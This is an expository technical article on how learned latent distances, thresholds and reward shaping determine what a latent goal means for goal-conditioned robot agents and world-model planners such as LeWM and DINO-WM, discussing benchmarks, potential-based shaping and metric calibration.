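# How learned distances fix the meaning of latent goals

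## What does a goal vector tell an agent to do?

A goal-conditioned agent has a policy or planner that takes a description of the goal as an input. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it observes. A planner runs candidate action sequences through a world model (a learned predictor of how observations change under actions) and picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome. Most of this research belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A goal-conditioned agent learns a family of tasks, rather than the one task an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns, and a user switches tasks by changing the goal input. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Kaelbling in 1993. They credit Schaul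 and colleagues with training a single value function and a single policy for all goals in 2015.

In a simulated robot task, the goal can be a list of coordinates, such as the spot where a box should end up. When the agent sees through a camera, it's often easier to give it a picture of the desired outcome. An encoder, a learned function that maps observations to vectors in a latent space, turns this picture into a latent goal, written $z_g$. The agent must then bring the world into a state whose encoding is close to $z_g$.

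"Close" needs a definition, and the vector doesn't contain one. Someone has to choose a distance $d$ between latent points. It may measure straight-line separation, or the time needed to reach the goal, and it may even differ between going and returning. Often someone also has to choose a threshold $\varepsilon$, the largest distance from the latent goal that still counts as success. Together these choices fix the success set, the set of all states that count as having reached the goal:

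$$S_g = \{\, s : d(\mathrm{enc}(s),\, z_g) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

In *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration*, Chenu, Serris and colleagues (2022) define nearly the same set for hand-chosen goal coordinates. They call the threshold an "environment-dependent hyper-parameter", meaning a number the designer sets separately for each environment.

The goal vector is one of four parts of that formula, and the other three can change while it stays fixed. For this reason, Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair consisting of the embedding $z_g$ and a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has achieved it. In their simplest example, an agent has $N$ separate objectives, and the goal vector has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. If the second objective is to collect keys, nobody could work that out from the position of the 1, because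 the meaning comes from the reward function attached to that entry. A latent goal depends on its attached function just as much, even though it looks more informative because it comes from a picture.

### The same numbers in real benchmarks

In the standard robot-arm tasks, the goal vector alone does not determine what counts as success. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) released simulated tasks for an arm called Fetch, in which every goal is a list of three numbers. These numbers give the desired position of the gripper in the reaching task and of a box in the pushing task. *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion* (2023) specifies the goal mapping for each task: it reads entries 0 to 2 of the state for reaching and entries 3 to 5 for pushing, with a tolerance of 0.05 (5 cm) in both. If the gripper is at the target but the box is far away, the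 agent succeeds under the reaching mapping and fails under the pushing mapping.

The same suite has tasks in which a robotic hand turns an object in its palm, and the goal is a seven-number pose (three for position, four for rotation). For a block or an egg, in the variants that set both position and rotation, Plappert and colleagues require the position to be within 1 cm of the goal and the rotation within 0.1 radians. For a pen, they allow 5 cm and ignore rotation about its long axis, even though the goal vector still has all four rotation numbers.

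Success thresholds also vary. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which used a similar arm, counted a sliding puck as delivered if it stopped within 20 cm of the target. The 2018 suite requires 5 cm. On a flat table, that shrinks the region of success by a factor of sixteen without changing the format of the goal. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses 5 cm for its arm tasks, half a metre for an ant-like robot in a U-shaped maze and 2 metres for a spiral maze.

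A goal vector doesn't constrain the parts of the state that the goal mapping drops. Chenu and colleagues describe a car in a maze whose goals are $(x, y)$ positions. The car's heading isn't part of the goal, so a car that arrives facing a wall has succeeded, even if it can no longer reach the next position without crashing. They describe a similar failure for a humanoid robot that should stand up by moving its torso through a series of heights. The robot can reach the first height by jumping, then land in a state from which it can't reach the next. Both outcomes are in the success set, so the fault lies in how the designer defined that set.

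### One vector, two goals: the gripper and the block

A toy case with two numbers makes the point exact. A robot has to put its gripper on one mark and a block on another. Write each state as (gripper error, block error) in centimetres, so that the goal state is $(0, 0)$. Consider two ways the robot might end up:

- In state A, $(2, 0)$, the block is perfectly placed and the gripper is 2 cm off.
- In state B, $(0, 10)$, the gripper is perfectly placed and the block is 10 cm off.

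One encoder, the gripper encoder, maps $(x, y)$ to $(x, 0.1y)$, which shrinks block errors tenfold. A second, the block encoder, maps $(x, y)$ to $(0.1x, y)$, which shrinks gripper errors tenfold. Both map the goal state to the same latent goal, $z_g = (0, 0)$. In both cases, the distance is straight-line distance and the threshold is 1.5.

| Final state | Distance under the gripper encoder | Distance under the block encoder |
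|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0) | 2, failure | 0.2, success |
| B = (0, 10) | 1, success | 10, failure |

The verdicts are opposite because the two encoders define different success sets. Under the gripper encoder, the set is an ellipse that allows up to 1.5 cm of gripper error and up to 15 cm of block error. Under the block encoder, the ellipse is longer in the direction of gripper error instead. Someone who prints the goal vector sees $(0, 0)$ in both cases and can't tell which goal the robot has.

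Changing the threshold alone can also change which states count as successes. With the gripper encoder, lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes both A and B fail, and raising it to 2.5 makes both succeed. Different pairs of encoder and distance can also produce the same successes. An encoder that leaves the state unchanged, paired with the distance $\sqrt{\Delta x^2 + 0.01\,\Delta y^2}$, gives exactly the same success set as the gripper encoder. The encoder and distance affect the outcome only through the number $D(s) = d(\mathrm{enc}(s), z_g)$ that they jointly assign to each state of the world.

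Different vectors can also represent the same goal. If we add 5 to both outputs of the block encoder, the latent goal becomes $(5, 5)$, but every distance stays the same, and therefore so does every verdict. The numbers in a goal vector have meaning only relative to the encoder that produced them.

### What the designer uses the distance for

So far the distance has served only as a pass-or-fail test. Designers also use distances for other purposes, and a mistake in the distance has different consequences in each:

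- As a **success test**, the distance decides which states pass. The agent gets one reward inside the success set and another outside it.
- As a **dense reward** or a **planning cost**, the distance itself is the quantity that the agent optimises, so it also ranks the failures.
- As a **progress estimate**, the distance guides learning or search toward a goal that the designer has defined in some other way, for example as an exact match with a given state.

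In the first two cases the distance is part of the goal, so changing it would change what a perfect optimiser does. When the distance only estimates progress, a bad estimate can mislead the agent, sometimes badly, but it doesn't change what counts as success.

Andrychowicz and colleagues base the reward on the success test. The agent receives −1 on each step at which the object lies outside the tolerance and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, since it is the same for a near miss as for a distant one, and the same for an exact match as for a state just inside the tolerance. So an agent that has never succeeded has nothing to learn from. Hindsight experience replay addresses this by storing each failed episode a second time under a goal that the agent did happen to reach, and recomputing the rewards for that goal. The success test therefore also determines which accidental outcomes the agent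 learns from as if it had intended them.

A dense reward, typically $-\alpha\, d(\mathrm{enc}(s), z_g)$ with some positive $\alpha$, gives the agent a signal at every step. A planner instead compares predicted outcomes by a planning cost, which it minimises. This cost is often the distance from the last predicted latent to the latent goal. Neither the reward nor the planning cost needs a threshold. Suppose that the robot with the gripper and the block has no time to fix both errors and must end in A or in B. Under both encoders, both states fail a success test with a threshold of 0.1, so the test gives the robot no reason to choose either. If the planning cost is the distance, the robot chooses B under the gripper encoder (1 against 2) and A under the block encoder (0.2 against 10). When the goal is out of reach, the goal vector effectively tells the agent only how to rank the states it can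 reach.

An agent trained on a distance reward optimises a different quantity from the original success reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) understates this change when it presents the distance reward as a way to "reshape" a success reward that is too sparse to learn from.

It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried replacing their success reward with several based on the distance between object and target, and their agents then solved none of the three tasks, with or without hindsight replay. Rescaling the distances, clipping the large ones and adding a term that drew the gripper to the object didn't help. They suggest that the agents failed because of the "huge discrepancy" between the shaped reward and the success condition, and because a distance reward penalizes clumsy early attempts. They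 did see some agents learn to leave the box alone. That behaviour makes sense when failures are ranked, because an untouched box stays where it was, while a bad push leaves it farther from the target. Under the success test both outcomes score the same, so a bad push is not penalized more than leaving the box alone.

Plappert and colleagues later found a milder effect. Agents with hindsight replay could learn the Fetch tasks from dense rewards too, though they did better with sparse ones. Without hindsight replay, dense rewards were typically easier to learn from. They argue that a dense reward "biases the policy towards a specific strategy". For example, it may be best to grip an object properly before turning it, but the reward favours turning it toward the goal at once. They add that the network that estimates future reward has a much simpler function to learn when it only has to separate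 success from failure. Neither set of experiments establishes whether the dense reward changed the goal or made learning harder. An agent that fails in training may have failed to optimise its reward, and we can't tell from these results what a perfect optimiser of the dense reward would have done.

### Rescaling the distance

When a distance is used as a success test, replacing it with its square changes nothing, as long as the threshold $\varepsilon$ also becomes $\varepsilon^2$. Squaring preserves order (the nearer of two states stays nearer), so exactly the same states pass. The same holds for every strictly increasing function $f$, because $D(s) \le \varepsilon$ exactly when $f(D(s)) \le f(\varepsilon)$.

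A dense reward adds up distances over time, though, and preserving the order of individual distances doesn't always preserve the order of their sums. Suppose that the block is in place and the gripper is 3 cm from its target, with an obstacle in between. The gripper encoder's latent distances equal the distances in centimetres. With two steps left, the robot can stay put, at distances 3 and 3, or go around the obstacle, at distances 5 and then 0.

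With the plain distance, the total is 3 + 3 = 6 for staying and 5 + 0 = 5 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour and reaches the goal. With the squared distance, the totals are 9 + 9 = 18 for staying and 25 + 0 = 25 for the detour, so the robot stays where it is and never succeeds. Both versions have the same goal vector, the same success set and the same ordering of states. The length of the episode also matters. If the robot has a third step, which it can spend at the goal, the squared totals become 27 for staying and 25 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour again.

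A planner that scores only the final state avoids this problem if it predicts a single outcome for each plan, but not if it averages over uncertain outcomes. For example, a plan with an even chance of ending at distance 0 or 5 averages 2.5, so it ranks above a plan that always ends at distance 3. With squared distances, the averages are 12.5 and 9, and the ranking reverses. Multiplying every distance by the same positive constant, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls positive linear scaling, doesn't change the ranking in any of these cases if distance is the only term in the reward. If the reward has other terms, such as a bonus for success, the constant changes how much distance counts relative to them, which can change the ranking.

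### Potential-based shaping

A distance can guide an agent without being part of its goal, but simply adding a reward for moving in the right direction doesn't achieve this. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained a simulated bicycle rider with a reward for driving toward the goal and no penalty for driving away. The rider learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, because it collected the reward again on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal.

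Klassen illustrates the fault with a simple example, a row of states leading to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. If each step toward the goal gets a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. A round trip therefore gives a net reward of 1, and with no discounting an agent can repeat it forever.

The repair is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, let the designer give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the difference

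$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which the agent weights each later step a little less. In the row of states, let the potential rise by 3 with every step toward the goal. A step back then loses the 3 that the step forward gained, and the round trip costs 2, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

The reason this works in general is that the terms cancel. Add up the shaping rewards along a path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, each with its discount, and every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is

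$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term shrinks to zero if the path goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, and it is exactly zero if the path ends in a final state with potential zero. In both cases the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping adds this same total for every policy, so the best policy without shaping remains the best with it. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, as Klassen notes, because the equation holds for any policy.

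Minus the distance to the goal is a natural potential. One test case in the slides is a grid world where the agent receives a reward of -1 per step until it reaches the far corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. The potential is minus the number of grid moves to the corner, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the steps still needed. The experiments also used half of that value, which is off by a factor of two as an estimate of the remaining steps but keeps the corner as the goal.

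In the gripper and block example, suppose success means that a ruler shows both errors below half a centimetre, and each step before success gives a reward of −1. Ignore discounting, and use the latent distance only as a potential, set to zero once the robot succeeds. At the starting state $(2, 10)$, the distance under the gripper encoder is 2.24. A robot that fixes the gripper first receives a shaping reward of 1.24 for that and then 1 for the block. A robot that fixes the block first receives 0.24 and then 2, for the same total of 2.24. Under the block encoder, the total is larger and the timing is very different (almost nothing for the gripper, almost 10 for the block), but both orders again give the same total. A robot that is just starting to learn will probably try different things first under the two encoders, but once it has finished learning, it will do equally well under both, as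 measured by the ruler.

Squaring the distance is harmless here too, since the proof holds wherever $\Phi$ comes from, but the added reward must have the difference form. Ng, Harada and Russell show that any other added reward can make a worse policy look optimal unless one knows more about the environment, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this to some cases where one does know more. Adding the negative distance to a success reward as a dense reward doesn't have the difference form, so in some environments it changes what the agent should do.

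Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives perhaps the clearest explanation of a potential. Many agents keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward that follows each action in each state. Wiewiora proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without shaping whose Q-values start at the potential. The distance therefore serves as an initial estimate of future reward, which experience can overwrite.

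The guarantee concerns the optimal policy, which an agent with limited training may never reach. A bad first guess can slow learning greatly or leave the agent stuck with a poor policy. Even a reasonable guess does not always speed up training much. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that training converged only marginally faster. It also found potential-based terms much more robust to changes of scale than ordinary shaping terms. The theorem gives a reason to expect this, because a potential multiplied by ten is still a potential, while an ordinary distance term multiplied by ten can outweigh the task reward.

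The cancellation also requires the last potential to be zero, a condition that is easy to break by accident. Suppose that training episodes stop after 50 steps whether or not the robot has succeeded, and that the designer leaves the potential as it is. The leftover term then rewards the robot according to its final distance. Before discounting, a failure in B scores 1 higher than a failure in A under the gripper encoder, and a failure in A scores 9.8 higher than one in B under the block encoder, so the distance ranks failures again. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, successful or not, removes the leftover term.

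## Which differences count under Euclidean distance in a learned space?

In the gripper and block example, each encoder is a one-line formula that shows how much a centimetre of either error adds to the distance. An encoder for camera images is a neural network, often with millions of parameters, so these contributions are harder to read off. Euclidean distance weights every latent direction equally, but the encoder's training loss determines how far apart two scenes are in latent space, and therefore which differences between them count.

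### Distance in an autoencoder's latent space

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, trained robot arms with a latent distance as the only reward. In their method, RIG, a robot first acts at random and collects images (100 for a simulated reaching task, 10,000 for the harder tasks). A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns to compress each image into a short vector and to reconstruct the image from it. The robot then practises on latent goals, many of them random samples from the latent space, and its reward is

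$$r = -\lVert z - z_g \rVert_A, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_A = \sqrt{v^\top A\, v}$$

where $z$ is the encoding of the current image. The matrix $A$ sets the weight of each latent dimension. If $A$ is the identity matrix $I$, this is ordinary Euclidean distance. If the latent is simply the pair of gripper and block errors, a diagonal $A$ with entries 1 and 0.01 reproduces the gripper encoder's distance.

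The VAE itself offers a candidate for $A$. Its encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution for each image, with a mean $\mu(s)$ and a variance for every dimension, and RIG uses the mean as the encoding. Setting $A$ to the inverse of the variances gives the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference in units of the encoder's own uncertainty. The log-probability of the latent goal under this Gaussian is

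$$\log q(z_g \mid s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu(s) - z_g \rVert_A^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det \Sigma(s) + \text{constant}$$

where $\Sigma(s)$ is the diagonal matrix of variances. If the variances are the same for every image, reducing the squared distance is the same thing as making the latent goal more probable given what the camera sees. In practice the encoder outputs different variances for different images, so the middle term varies too and the match is only approximate.

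In the pushing task, $A = I$ worked much better than the Mahalanobis choice. Nair and colleagues suspect that some of the variances are tiny, which makes the rewards huge. A dimension with a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, gets a weight of 10,000 in the squared distance. They add that both choices have the same effect, since both bring $z$ close to $z_g$. This is true for an exact match, but $A$ still changes how near misses rank, as it does for the gripper and the block. The experiment shows which reward was easier to learn from, but not whether the two would favour different failures.

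RIG's latent distance did track something physical. On a real arm, the puck ended up an average of 4.5 cm from its target over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight experience replay with a reward based on pixel differences. Pixel distance is a poor measure because two images of nearly the same arrangement can differ in many pixels. Distances in the latent space of an ordinary autoencoder, which has no probabilistic interpretation, often led to no meaningful behaviour. RIG also keeps training its VAE on new images as the robot improves, so the same goal image can specify slightly different goals early and late in training.

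### How the training loss allots distance

A VAE's loss doesn't mention goals. It has a reconstruction term, which sums errors over pixels, and a penalty on the latent distribution. For a dimension with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image, in which case the dimension carries no information. To tell two scenes apart, the encoder has to move their means apart or shrink the variance, and both raise the penalty. It therefore tends to separate scenes where doing so saves the most pixel error. A robot arm that swings across the picture changes thousands of pixels, while a small puck may change only a few dozen. If the user cares about the puck, the loss has no way of taking that into account.

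Training with a different loss can give quite different distances on the same recordings. *Wish You Were Here* (Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues, 2021) compared a VAE with an encoder trained for temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), both on a robot's state readings. TCC takes a moment in one demonstration, finds its nearest neighbour in a second, and then finds that neighbour's nearest neighbour in the first. The loss is low when the round trip ends where it began. Moments at the same stage of a task therefore end up close together, even if the arms took different routes to get there.

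A nearest-neighbour classifier identified how far the task had progressed in new demonstrations of plugging in an audio cable. It was 79.2% accurate with TCC encodings and 63.6% accurate with VAE encodings. Agents with the TCC encoder performed almost as well as agents with hand-made features on most tasks, but much worse on the cable insertion. Davchev and colleagues suspect that contact explains the gap. The hand-made features include the distance from the plug to the bottom of the socket, and the TCC loss has no term that emphasizes this distance.

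### Choosing a threshold in latent units

A tolerance of 5 cm has no direct counterpart in latent space. Davchev and colleagues get their threshold from the demonstrations. They encode each one, measure the latent distance between states $m$ steps apart, and set

$$\varepsilon = \mu + k\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the mean and standard deviation of those distances and $k$ is a number the designer picks. They used $m = 10$ for the two easier tasks and $m = 5$ for the two that need precise alignment. "Reached" then means roughly "no farther from the goal than the demonstrator typically moves in $m$ steps", which is a second or half a second at the robots' ten steps per second. This rule has the advantage that multiplying all the encodings by ten also multiplies the threshold by ten, so the success set stays the same. But it also makes the success set depend on the demonstrator's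 pace, since slower demonstrations give a stricter test.

The choice of $m$ affected learning in a task where two arms align the tips of two cables. Demonstrators slow down at the delicate stages, so with $m = 1$ many of the measured distances are close to zero. This makes the threshold so small that some states that should count earn no reward, and the agent learned less well. A window that is too large rewards states that shouldn't count.

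No such threshold is quite safe for the cable insertion, because a plug can be within $\varepsilon$ of the goal configuration and still be outside the socket. Davchev and colleagues therefore use the latent test only to relabel past attempts with other goals, and use a separate reward from the simulator to determine whether the plug is in. They also keep a growing collection of final states from successful runs and give the agent a random one as its goal in each episode. This worked better than using a single goal state, presumably because many different end states count as "plugged in" and one latent point represents them badly.

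A similar problem arises when an agent has to reach several goals in a row. Chenu and colleagues call a success state *valid* if the agent can reach the next goal from it and *invalid* otherwise, as with the car that arrives facing a wall. A learned encoder can cause the same problem as their hand-chosen coordinates. If it ignores the car's heading, it gives a car facing the wall and a car facing the exit the same encoding, and no distance threshold, however small, can separate them.

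Their remedy leaves the success set alone and lets the episode continue after each success. The estimated value of a move that reaches goal $i$ and ends in state $s'$ becomes

$$1 + \gamma\, V(s', i+1)$$

where $V(s', i+1)$ is the value of pursuing the next goal from there. With two goals and $\gamma$ close to 1, arriving in a valid state is worth about 2 and arriving in an invalid one is worth only 1. The agent needs the goal's index as an extra input, since what it should prepare for depends on its place in the sequence. In the maze, a variant that ended the task at each success didn't learn this difference. The distance still accepts both arrivals, and the preference between them comes entirely from the goal that follows.

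### LeWorldModel and DINO-WM

Planners depend on the distance even more directly than RIG, because they have no trained policy between the distance and the choice of action. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a world model, LeWM, on recorded images and actions without rewards. Its encoder has about 5 million parameters and turns an image into 192 numbers. Its predictor has about 10 million parameters and predicts the next encoding from recent encodings and an action. The two learn together by minimising the squared prediction error $\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$.

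On its own, this loss allows collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same point and so makes every prediction perfect. Every state would then be at distance zero from every goal, and every success set would contain all states. To prevent this, LeWM adds a term called the Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer (SIGReg), which projects a batch of encodings onto 1,024 random directions and penalises each projection for departing from a standard bell curve. If every projection matches this curve, the encodings form an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same variance in every direction.

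LeWM's planning cost is the squared Euclidean distance between the latent predicted $H$ steps ahead and the latent goal:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

LeWM minimises this distance with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones around those and repeats. The robot carries out the first few actions and then plans again.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) had already used the same planning cost with a frozen encoder, DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a large and varied collection of images. Only the predictor was trained. DINOv2 describes an image patch by patch, so the latent records what is in each part of the picture. Zhou and colleagues argue that perception is a general skill that benefits from internet-scale data. Because the encoder was frozen, people who had never seen the robot's task largely determined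 which visual differences add to the distance from the goal.

In LeWM, the prediction loss favours features that the predictor can forecast, and SIGReg spreads the encodings equally over all 192 dimensions, whatever those dimensions represent. When Maes and colleagues made an object jump to a random place mid-recording, the prediction error rose sharply in all three environments they tried. When they changed an object's colour instead, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. Position therefore seems to count for more than colour. In Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, a linear readout recovers the block's location almost perfectly (correlation .986) and its angle fairly well (.902). But when they decoded latents into pictures of a robot arm with a cube, details such as the gripper's angle were partly lost.

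### Metric leverage

A readout only shows that the latent contains some piece of information. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that information also affects the distance. It compares the squared latent distance between pairs of images with the squared distance between their underlying states, such as the positions of the robot and the block. The comparison uses the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the two distances rank the pairs. It is 1 if pairs farther apart in state are always farther apart in latent space, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

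For Push-T, the correlation was .13 with LeWM and .70 with DINO-WM. For Cube, where an arm moves a cube, it was .00 and .46, respectively. Yet a linear readout from LeWM explains about 99% of the variance in the cube's position. But the same kind of readout does worse than a constant guess on one of the two numbers that describe the gripper's rotation, so lost information may explain some of the mismatch in Cube.

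To explain the gap, Hu and colleagues define the *metric leverage* of a latent direction as its average contribution to the squared distance between two randomly drawn encodings. Take the principal directions of the encodings, along which the coordinates $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are uncorrelated, and let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of $c_j$. The squared distance is the sum of the squared coordinate differences. For two independent draws the means cancel and the variances add, so

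$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c_j - c_j')^2\big] = 2\lambda_j$$

A direction with a hundredth of the variance has a hundredth of the leverage.

The gripper encoder shows why a readout can fail to reveal this. Suppose the gripper error $x$ and the block error $y$ vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The latent is $(x, 0.1y)$, so the gripper direction has leverage 2 and the block direction 0.02. Multiplying the second number by ten recovers the block error exactly. But the block accounts for only 1% of the average squared distance, so a planner that minimises this distance will give it little weight.

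Proposition 4.1 in Hu and colleagues generalises the example. Let $d_q$ of the $d_z$ latent coordinates hold the task state, scaled down by a factor $\alpha$, and let the rest be unrelated noise with variance 1. Dividing by $\alpha$ recovers the state perfectly. If everything is Gaussian, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between squared latent distance and squared state distance is

$$\rho = \left(1 + \frac{d_z - d_q}{\alpha^4 d_q}\right)^{-1/2}$$

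which goes to zero as $\alpha$ shrinks. For the gripper encoder, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and one coordinate of each kind, it is 0.01.

The formula also gives a low correlation when no direction is small. With $\alpha = 1$, which corresponds to the round cloud SIGReg is designed to produce, it reduces to $\sqrt{d_q/d_z}$. Six state variables in 192 dimensions, as in Push-T, would give about .18, not far from the measured .13. The comparison is rough, and it fails for Cube, where the formula gives .22 but Hu and colleagues measured .00. In Push-T, little besides the robot and the block moves in the image, so the other 186 dimensions can't hold much unrelated noise. They may hold curved functions of the same positions and angles, which would also distort distances. The proposition proves that a decodable state can have almost no influence on distance, but not that this happened in LeWM.

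Leverage is also an average over random pairs, while a planner compares outcomes that are reachable from one starting point. If every candidate plan leaves the gripper in the same place, the ranking depends only on the block, even if the block's leverage is small. This may partly explain why LeWM still succeeds in about 64% of Cube episodes with a correlation of zero.

### Calibrating the distance to the task

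Hu and colleagues propose to correct the distance during training. Their method, SCALE, adds a third term to LeWM's loss. At each training step it samples 4,096 pairs of images, half from within the same short clip and half from different episodes. For pair $k$, let $\tilde x_k$ be the squared latent distance and $\tilde y_k$ the squared state distance, each standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the sample. The new term is

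$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde x_k\, \tilde y_k$$

where $K$ is the number of pairs. The sum divided by $K$ is the correlation between the two lists, so the loss is zero when they agree perfectly. SCALE needs the true state from the simulator during training, but afterwards it plans from images alone, with the same planning cost as LeWM.

The control model, Aux, is trained on the same state information, but through a small extra network that must predict the state from the latent. This rewards the encoder for making the state readable, but not for making differences in state contribute much to the distance, because the extra network can amplify weak directions. If planners only needed the state to be readable, Aux should do as well as SCALE.

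The table gives each model's Spearman correlation and then its planning success. Planning uses iCEM, a variant of CEM, and success is averaged over five search budgets and two training runs. Reacher is a two-jointed arm, and the last two tasks are navigation.

| Task | LeWM | Aux | SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | .13, 63.9% | .18, 69.1% | .77, 68.3% | .70, 51.7% |
| Reacher | .18, 78.8% | .17, 80.0% | .53, 81.4% | .46, 73.3% |
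| Cube | .00, 64.3% | .03, 68.4% | .56, 70.8% | .46, 62.5% |
| Two-Room | .41, 82.5% | .41, 83.3% | .77, 92.7% | .85, 98.2% |
| PointMaze | .52, 80.9% | .52, 78.7% | .80, 83.4% | .50, 90.4% |

SCALE beats LeWM on all five tasks. It also does so with plain CEM, where the gains range from 11.7 points on Two-Room to 0.3 on Reacher, though the Reacher gain is well within the noise. Two-Room is the best evidence that the distance itself matters, because LeWM already encodes the agent's position there almost perfectly, and Aux adds less than a point while SCALE adds ten points. Maes and colleagues had noticed that LeWM did relatively badly in this very simple environment, and suggested that SIGReg was forcing a scene with few moving parts into a high-dimensional Gaussian.

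On Push-T, however, supervision with the true state (Aux) improves planning slightly more than SCALE does, although Aux's distances are hardly better aligned than LeWM's. Hu and colleagues suggest that a precise record of the block's pose helps on this task. Aux also predicts the outcomes of actions a little more accurately.

A well-aligned distance doesn't guarantee good planning either. DINO-WM has a far higher correlation than LeWM on Push-T and succeeds less often, probably because its prediction error, relative to the spread of its latents, is about eight times as large. Hu and colleagues prove a bound that separates these two sources of error. Among $M$ candidate plans, the excess squared state distance of the chosen plan over the best one is at most

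$$2 s_q\sqrt{M(1-\rho)} \;+\; \text{a term that vanishes when predictions are exact}$$

where $s_q$ is the standard deviation of the squared state distances among the candidates and $\rho$ is the correlation for those candidates and that goal. The bound is loose. With 300 candidates and a correlation of .9, the first term alone allows an excess of 11 standard deviations. Cube also has a result that neither error explains well, since DINO-WM predicts about as accurately as LeWM there, has the better-aligned distance, and still does no better.

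Stronger calibration can lower the success rate. In a single training run on PointMaze, success was 80.2% without the correlation loss, 91.7% with a weight of 0.03, 83.4% with the standard weight of 0.1, and 75.2% with a weight of 1.

### Who chooses the state variables?

In SCALE, part of the goal's meaning comes from a list of state variables that its designers chose, rather than from the encoder's training. For Cube, there are nine variables: three for the gripper's position, two for its rotation, one for how far it is open, and three for the cube's position. SCALE standardises each variable, so each contributes equally to the average squared state distance. Although the task is to move the cube, the cube's position therefore makes up only a third of the target, and the gripper makes up the rest.

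The list leaves out the cube's orientation, so a cube in the right place but turned the wrong way adds nothing to the state distance. It encodes the gripper's rotation by the sine and cosine of twice the angle, so a half turn counts as no change. That is sensible for a gripper with two identical fingers, but it is still a decision about which states are the same. Standardising also makes the distance depend on the training data, because the unit for each variable is its spread in the recordings. If the cube rarely moved in them, a centimetre of cube error would count for more.

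Hu and colleagues checked how much the selection of variables matters by replacing it with the simulator's full state, which for Cube has 22 variables. Average success changed by at most 1.2 points in seven of eight comparisons and rose by 2.6 points in the eighth, on PointMaze. Each comparison rests on one training run. The result suggests that adding velocities and redundant variables does little harm. The comparisons don't test a list that omits something the user cares about, since both lists for Cube include the cube's position. If the list covered only the gripper, the correlation loss would push the encoder to treat a misplaced cube as a near match, even though the goal image showed where the cube belonged.

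## What does the agent pursue when it is far from the goal?

A distance can put wrong states in the success set, like the car that arrives facing a wall, or it can misorder the states outside a correct success set. These two errors look alike in a failed run. Misordering does no harm to a planner that can search all the way to the goal, because the latent goal is at distance zero from itself and no other outcome scores lower. But LeWM's planner looks only 25 steps ahead. If the goal is 75 steps away, its plans usually end outside the success set, so for most of the trip the agent heads for whichever of those end states is nearest to the goal in latent space.

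*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) explains that the agent has the most trouble with detours. When the way to the goal leads through a doorway, the latent distance may have to rise before it falls. If a plan ends during the rise, its first steps look worse than staying still. A longer planning horizon can reveal the benefit of the detour, but it also enlarges the search and lets prediction errors accumulate over more steps.

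### Low-cost regions in Two-Room

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies these failures in Two-Room, where a dot moves between two rooms through a doorway. The camera views the rooms from above, and the picture depends only on the dot's position. Even so, LeWM's success rate at reaching goals in the other room fell from 91% when they were 25 recorded steps away to 66% at 50 steps and 27% at 75. In every failed episode, the agent got stuck in one region until time ran out.

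A cost map comes from placing the dot at each of 1,882 free positions on a grid, encoding each picture and computing its squared Euclidean distance to the latent goal. The map always has a basin around the goal. For one goal, the cost at each position was compared with the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the rankings of positions by cost and by path length agreed closely (Spearman correlation .91). Over all positions, the correlation was −.17, so a lower cost was, if anything, a weak sign of being farther away.

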